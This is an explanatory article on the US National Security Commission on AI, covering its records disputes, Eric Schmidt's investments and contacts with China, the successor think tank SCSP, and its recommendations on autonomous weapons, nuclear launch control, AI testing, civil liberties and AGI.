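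The commission released records in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. They included working group papers, outside presentations, and emails to and from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. One presentation endorsed AI tools for screening job applicants. A report on Chinese surveillance called its consequences "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. In an August 2019 email published by EPIC, Schmidt wrote that some of the most innovative uses of AI would appear first in China because of its lack of regulation and large, forgiving market for start-ups. EPIC's summaries of the batches mention no case of a commissioner steering a recommendation towards an employer, though redactions limit what the records could reveal. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute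 Resolved* (2021).

### What members had to disclose

EPIC learned only the length of Schmidt's financial disclosure form. It reported in January 2021 that the form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no more than a dozen. The commission withheld every page, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis by one of EPIC's lawyers.

Withholding the commissioners' financial disclosures was normal. Commissioners were "special government employees", a legal category for outsiders whom the government expects to use for no more than 130 days a year. Such employees may keep their outside jobs and investments but must report their financial interests to government ethics officials, usually on a confidential form. Voters and journalists cannot check that form, so the system depends on the ethics officials to notice conflicts of interest.

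The main prohibition, which is in criminal law, bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in any "particular matter" that affects their own financial interests. Warren (2022), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the secretary of defence, lists penalties of up to five years in prison or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each violation. Members of Pentagon advisory boards must also sign a statement that they will stay out of matters affecting anything they have disclosed. Other rules forbid special government employees from using public office for private gain or having subordinates do personal work on official time.

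Federal ethics rules apply the phrase "particular matter" to things like a contract or a regulation aimed at one industry, but not to broad policy options that affect a large and diverse group. A commissioner who owned shares in a cloud company would probably break the law by helping the Pentagon choose that company, but probably not by urging Congress to spend billions more on AI. Most of the commission's work was closer to the second case.

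### Schmidt's AI investments

In October 2022 Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. The first was in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI in its freight-management products. Schmidt had disclosed Beacon to the government, but nobody had publicly connected it to his official work until CNBC did. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. The main rule is narrow, however, so this finding clears him of illegality without settling whether he had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense.

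Warren thought he clearly had one. Citing the technology news site Protocol, she wrote that Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies, and that his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed defence contractors. One was Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for up to $950 million of work on a battle management system. That figure is a ceiling, so it is a poor guide to what the company earned. Another, Duality Technologies, won contracts from the Pentagon's advanced research agency while Schmidt was still chairman.

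In September 2020, Fortune (2020) reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups and had a huge holding in Alphabet, Google's parent company. But readers could not have worked out which recommendations might make him money without a list of the companies he had invested in.

Warren asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt had received a waiver from the ethics rules, whether officials knew about Beacon, and whether they had told him to sell it or step aside. The Pentagon may not have been the right place to ask. McFadden had noted that the commission was not part of the Defense Department, although Congress funded it with $10 million of the department's money, and EPIC describes Schmidt's form as one he filed with the commission. Warren also promoted a bill of hers that would make agencies publish ethics and recusal information for advisory committee members, which would have answered most of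 her questions.

### His contacts with China's AI industry

Schmidt also had financial and personal connections in China. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* (2024) reports that in 2019 a foundation he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm that has invested in many AI companies. Two years later the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and used it as an example of the competition facing the West.

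The same investigation, which WIRED also covered, published emails from September 2019. An employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic venture, asked the commission's staff whom he might meet about AI "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China that November. A research director at the commission replied that they would be "happy to help out". The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including writing a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. On the trip, Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now invests in Chinese AI companies. He also appeared at an event with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China, whose firm a House committee later investigated over its investments in Chinese companies.

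If commission staff did that work, they may have broken the rule against using official time for personal purposes. The emails don't show whether they did, because the names of those given the tasks are redacted and no staff recommendations appear. The meetings are easier to defend, since someone advising Congress on Chinese AI ought to talk to people who work in it. According to a Chinese summary of another meeting on the trip, Schmidt told Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. SCSP declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

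Schmidt's stake in Hillhouse counts against the theory that he exaggerated the Chinese threat for profit, because tighter controls on technology for China would tend to hurt Hillhouse's companies. The stake was also tiny compared with his fortune, which the Tech Transparency Project had put at $19 billion. The stronger objection to the stake is that lawmakers did not know about it when they listened to his warnings.

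### From the commission to SCSP

Schmidt announced SCSP four days after the commission dissolved, and it hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive, and Work joined its board. SCSP operates as a programme of the Schmidts' foundation, which also invested in the Hillhouse fund. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Chinese AI companies may therefore be funding SCSP indirectly. The inference is weak, because a company does not gain influence over a think tank merely because the think tank's donor earns a return on the company's shares.

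The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) continues the commission's work with many of the same people, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at its 2022 summit. But SCSP is a private body with no duty to open its meetings or release its emails, so the rights that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) won in court do not apply to it.

In late 2021, associates of Schmidt set up America's Frontier Fund, with Gilman Louie as chief executive, to invest private and government money in fields including AI and microelectronics. The fund resembled a proposal in the commission's final report for an investment consortium for new technology, modelled on In-Q-Tel, which Louie had founded. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* (2022) found a draft press release that named Schmidt among the directors and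 main funders, although the fund's website did not list him on the board. It was unclear how much public money the fund would receive.

The overlap extends to some of the report's supporters. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, called the report "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission", as quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). Her consulting firm had worked with Schmidt Futures, and she later sat on the boards of both SCSP and America's Frontier Fund.

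### How far the members' interests explain the advice

Winters writes that the large companies on the commission stood to profit from its recommendations, and this is plainly true of some recommendations. A military that builds shared computing infrastructure will probably buy much of it from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. Faster Pentagon purchasing helps start-ups such as Rebellion Defense, which cannot wait years for a contract. More green cards for AI researchers would give every technology company more people to hire.

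The chip subsidies are a less clear case. No commissioner worked for a chipmaker, but an investment firm that Schmidt founded held nearly a million shares in Navitas Semiconductor. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* argues that he and his "proxies" did much to shape the subsidy law. Schmidt has encouraged this view. Warren quotes him as saying that the commission helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion". Since the campaign for the subsidies predated the final report, both he and his critics may overstate his influence.

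Other recommendations brought the members' companies no obvious benefit or would have disadvantaged them. Export controls on chipmaking machines did not directly benefit cloud providers. The Digital Service Academy would have competed with the companies for graduates and made the government less dependent on contractors. Mandatory risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI would have meant more work for anyone selling such systems. The inclusion of these recommendations is evidence that the commission did not exist only to enrich its members.

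A financial interest is a reason to check a recommendation more carefully, because the person might have made it whether or not it was sound, but it does not show that the recommendation is wrong. Others with less to gain also wanted far more research money. Rasser's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, was urging $25 billion a year by 2025, according to Fortune. It was not fully independent of the commission, since Flournoy had co-founded it and Work had once run it. The best reason to doubt the $32 billion figure is that the United States kept its lead without the money, and that reason does not depend on Schmidt's investments in AI companies.

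The commission's defenders can also say that Congress got what it asked for. Lawmakers wanted advice on a technology that private companies were developing faster than the government, and most of the people who understood it best worked for those companies. Both parties chose people from industry. Devin Nunes, a Republican, appointed Catz, and Adam Smith, a Democrat, nominated Horvitz. The defence secretary, James Mattis, chose Moore, from Google, according to NSCAI's list of members. The commissioners called themselves "a diverse group of technologists, business executives" and academics in *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021).

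This is a good defence of having executives on the commission, but it is weaker as a defence of having so few people to argue with them. John Davisson, a senior lawyer at EPIC, told Nextgov that industry deserved a voice but that the commission needed more representatives of civil society and human rights groups, because its advice went beyond military purchasing to rules on AI that would affect everyone. Clyburn was the closest the commission had to such a member. FACA describes advisory bodies as a useful source of "diverse opinions" as well as expertise, and directs Congress to require a fair balance of viewpoints when it creates one. Davisson's complaint does not depend on corruption, since honest executives can also overlook harms that their work gives them little reason to think about. Congress could have addressed it by giving two or three of the 15 seats to people from outside industry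 and government, which would have left plenty of seats for engineers.

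## Weapons, safety and legal limits: what the report said and what critics found missing

Davisson's complaint that the commission had too few outsiders matters most for the chapters on weapons, testing and civil liberties, where the commissioners had to decide how far the government should limit its own use of AI. They backed autonomous weapons and opposed a treaty to ban them. They wanted far better testing but left others to set many of the limits on domestic surveillance.

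### The case against a ban

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and strike targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional arms, and campaigners want a treaty against them. In Chapter 4, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners gave four judgments:

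1. Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that American autonomous weapons are safe and reliable and that troops use them lawfully.
3. There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The commission does not support a global ban.

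The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbid attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. The commissioners argued that better target recognition would help with the first duty. According to a study NSCAI cites, mistaken identity caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. This does not show that software would make fewer such errors in the same conditions. The commissioners left human commanders to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

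The commissioners also thought a commander could stay accountable without approving every step. Once a person has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the machine may carry out the rest. How often it should stop for further approval depends on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a city needs more human checks than one under the sea, where little changes and few civilians are present. They wrote that requiring approval at each step would be "neither realistic nor desirable" and might lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons instead.

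The commissioners trusted the Pentagon largely because of a 2012 directive that requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Russia and China had published nothing similar. The commissioners added that Russia had sent poorly performing robot vehicles into combat in Syria, and that the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The Syrian case is real evidence of carelessness, but the advertisement is much weaker evidence of how China's armed forces test weapons. The commissioners acknowledged that any Chinese or Russian procedures would be secret.

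The commission gave three reasons for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons. Countries had not agreed on how to define them, nobody could verify compliance, and Russia and China would probably not keep their promises.

The lack of a definition is a poor reason not to negotiate, because diplomats often settle definitions during treaty talks, and the Pentagon had written one for its own directive. Verification is a much harder problem. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, since they may differ only in their software. Inspectors would need to read the code at short notice, and few armed forces would allow that, because an enemy could also use the code to learn how to defeat the weapon.

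The point about Russia and China depends on a prediction about their behaviour. If that prediction is right, a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey international law. The commissioners also feared that a treaty would split America's alliances, although they noted that none of the countries that have mutual defence agreements with the United States had backed one. They did not rule out limits on particular kinds of autonomous weapon if verification became possible.

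### The risk measures and the nuclear pledge

The commissioners accepted that the unchecked spread of these weapons could start or widen a war by accident. They proposed five sets of measures:

- The United States should state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same.
- It should discuss AI in its existing security talks with Russia and set up similar talks with China. These might lead to an agreement on how autonomous military systems behave near each other, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and to "automated escalation tripwires" that stop a machine from widening a conflict without human approval.
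- It should work with allies on standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons.
- The Pentagon and the Department of Energy should look for ways to verify future arms agreements without exposing military secrets. One idea was for weapons to keep tamper-proof records that inspectors could spot-check.
- The two departments should also fund research on preventing the weapons from spreading, such as locks against unauthorized users. The United States might share these with rivals, as it shared nuclear locks with the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

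The nuclear proposal is in tension with the case against a ban. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify a promise to keep machines out of launch decisions, but thought it could still be stabilizing because it answered "a classic prisoner's dilemma". The term is wrong, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an unenforceable promise achieves nothing. The commissioners described countries that would have less reason to automate their launch systems if they were confident that others were not doing so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. A promise can help create that expectation.

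The report's support for a pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands is more consistent with its opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons than it looks. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons endangers the country that does it, and American policy already reserved the decision for the president, so the United States would lose nothing by making the pledge even if others cheated. Autonomous weapons might win battles, so every party to a ban would have a reason to cheat, and those that complied would be at a disadvantage. The lack of verification is therefore a serious objection only where cheating brings an advantage, and a weaker one to banning types of autonomous weapon that have little military use or endanger their owners.

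The commissioners were inconsistent about international pressure. They said a ban on autonomous weapons would not put political pressure on the states most likely to misuse them, yet they wanted a "strong international pressure campaign" if Russia or China refused the nuclear pledge. They did not explain why pressure would work for the pledge but not for a ban.

The pledge also left room for AI to inform a launch decision. In an endnote, the commissioners said AI should help with early warning and with checking whether a reported missile launch was real. A president could therefore keep the sole power to launch while relying on AI for information about an attack. The commissioners also admitted that a leader who trusted machines more than subordinates might automate launches regardless of what other countries did.

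The United States soon fulfilled its part of the recommendation. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the document the commissioners had named, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This promise is somewhat broader than the one the commissioners proposed because it also covers actions that inform the decision. Since the commissioners were restating existing policy, the review is not strong evidence of their influence.

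China took longer to make such a commitment, and its representatives in unofficial talks were hesitant about it when the commission was writing. In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what the commissioners had wanted from Beijing, and it vindicates their view that China might agree to something unverifiable. It does not show that either country changed how it runs its nuclear forces. Russia was not a party to the statement.

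The United States suspended its strategic dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which closed the channel the commissioners had planned to use. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Economy and Chorzempa's October conversation at the Hoover Institution showed that a new dialogue was under discussion in 2026. The commissioners had asked for a standing channel that included military and security officials from both sides, so a general conversation about AI would only partly meet their request.

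### What the critics of autonomous weapons said

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and spokesman for the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that the report was "shocking and frightening". He warned that it could spread weapons that select whom to kill and lead to gross violations of international law.

The commissioners answered the legal objection by saying that a human must authorize the attack and remains responsible for the result. Sharkey's point about proliferation is harder for them to answer. They expected the weapons to spread anyway, because much of the software is public and makeshift versions need only commercial parts, and they doubted that a treaty would stop this. Campaigners often reply that a ban can discredit a weapon even among countries that don't join. Their usual example is the 1997 landmine treaty, which greatly reduced the trade in mines although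 the United States, Russia and China never joined. But the treaty's recent history also supports the commissioners' view. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, objected that autonomous weapons are unpredictable and endanger civilians. The commissioners largely agreed that current AI is unpredictable. They defended only autonomous weapons that are "properly designed and tested", so their defence depends on how good the tests are.

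Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, has focused on the danger that machines fighting faster than people can think could escalate a small clash into a large war before any leader has chosen one. A wargame run by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, provides some experimental support for this concern. The speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game, according to *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent to the commission before it finished its report.

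The commissioners were closer to their critics on this subject than Sharkey's reaction suggests. They warned that AI would leave less time to calm a crisis, and proposed talks and tripwires to help. Four days after the report appeared, the weapons expert Paul Scharre said at a Center for a New American Security panel that the report gave a whole chapter to these risks (CNAS 2021). He and a colleague had published a study of such confidence-building measures that January, and the commissioners cited it for the incidents agreement. Klare's objection still applies to the report as a whole, because the commissioners also wanted American forces to adopt AI quickly, partly to act faster than their enemies.

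### Testing and the Pentagon's procedures

The commissioners addressed unpredictability mainly in Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. They wrote that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, that engineers struggle to predict where those limits are, and that people tend to trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others.

The commissioners concluded that the testing methods used for older systems were "not sufficient" and that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed". TEVV stands for test and evaluation, verification and validation. These are checks, before and during use, that a system works as intended. The Pentagon would need to test AI continuously, because a system can change as its data changes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, would supply standards and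 tools. The commissioners also wanted more research on making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every department critical to national security. At the time, only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead.

This is hard to reconcile with the judgment in Chapter 4 that existing procedures can ensure safe and reliable weapons. The procedures may determine who must approve a weapon while TEVV supplies the evidence for the decision, but officials cannot ensure that a weapon is reliable if nobody yet knows how to test it properly. Chapter 4 refers readers to Chapter 7 for the necessary improvements, so the commissioners saw the connection. They should have said that the procedures could work once better tests existed. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, later quoted Chapter 7 in a study of AI testing for the Air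 Force.

A strike in 2026 raised doubts about another part of the Pentagon's procedures. During the American and Israeli war on Iran, the United States used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

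The Minab strike is relevant to the commissioners' claim that the Pentagon's rigorous targeting rules, with lawyers advising commanders at several levels, would keep the use of AI lawful. It does not show what an autonomous weapon would do, because Maven is targeting software. If the press reports are right, people had the authority to stop the strike but trusted bad information, which is the kind of failure Chapter 7 warned about.

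### Civil liberties and the missing limits

Chapter 8, *Upholding Democratic Values*, dealt with how the government's use of AI could affect American citizens. Intelligence agencies, border officials and the police can use AI to combine many small records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Private companies hold much of this information, and the courts had not settled when the government may obtain it. The chapter warned that facial recognition might be developing faster than the rules for its use, and cited research showing that some systems made more errors with women and people of colour.

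The commissioners wanted agencies to tell the public more about how they use AI, to test systems for privacy and fairness, and to give people harmed by a mistake a way to challenge it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, lists risk and impact assessments and audits among the proposals and notes that lawmakers could extend them to private companies.

The chapter has few outright prohibitions. The commissioners said they would "not endeavor to draw all of the lines" on what agencies may do. Instead they recommended a task force on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021).

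Davisson, the EPIC lawyer, praised the proposed risk assessments in comments to Nextgov, but objected that the commissioners had left binding limits to a later task force. An assessment makes an agency describe a system's dangers but doesn't necessarily stop the agency from using it. The commissioners could reply that a body focused on national security was the wrong one to write rules for the police, and that different agencies need different rules. That is a fair reason to leave some limits to others, but a less convincing one for setting so few, since the commissioners made exact recommendations on chipmaking equipment, tax credits and visas, and gave Congress draft laws on many other subjects.

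### The 2020 submission and AGI

The three groups that wrote to the commission in September 2020 study AI safety and other large-scale risks. They also wanted the United States to "retain its commercial and military edge in AI", so their requests are a useful test of how much safety advice the commissioners accepted within a strategy of staying ahead.

| What the three groups asked for | What the commissioners did |
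|---|---|
| Reward safety above speed in the Pentagon | Asked for stricter testing and rapid adoption, without ranking safety first |
| Hold talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Proposed talks with Russia and China on military AI |
| Fund more research on AI safety and ethics | Asked for more research on security, robustness and interpretability |
| Test for rare but catastrophic failures | Asked for aggressive stress testing and special review of high-risk systems |
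| Pay particular attention to AGI | Included a short passage and called for research on value alignment |

Some of these ideas were already in the commission's earlier papers, so the overlap does not prove that the submission changed anyone's mind. The groups and the commission disagreed most clearly about speed. The groups quoted the 2019 interim report's statement that "we must not allow technical hurdles to serve as excuses for inaction", and replied that the Pentagon should shorten its reviews only in highly unusual cases.

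NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) took its motto from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry". The commissioners thought hurrying would be dangerous if it made the public lose confidence in AI, but that delay would leave a later generation to fight with outdated tools. On this view, testing AI is partly a way to get it adopted. Many readers noticed "be quick" more than "don't hurry", as shown by FedScoop's headline *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*.

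The groups also wanted forecasters to give special attention to AGI, because it might arrive within "years or decades" and carried "tremendous risk and uncertainty". The commissioners' January draft has one paragraph on AGI. They wrote that it would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They added that the United States should not avoid working towards systems with more human-like abilities. The paragraph does not discuss how such systems might go wrong.

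The final report went further by acknowledging that AGI could be dangerous and calling for research on value alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It was one of the first official American documents to do so. One of its introductory chapters, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, also kept the section on more general AI. But none of the 16 main chapters is about AGI. In Chapter 4, "loss of control" refers to autonomous weapons, and the commissioners had in mind a remedy like the lock on a nuclear bomb. They proposed nothing comparable for a general AI system that its developers could no longer control.

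In early 2021, before ChatGPT, few people in government expected AGI soon, so the report's brevity on the subject is understandable. But the estimate of "decades" was more confident than the evidence allowed. The three groups had told the commissioners that researchers have a poor record of predicting when AI will advance, which was a good reason to prepare for AGI to arrive sooner.
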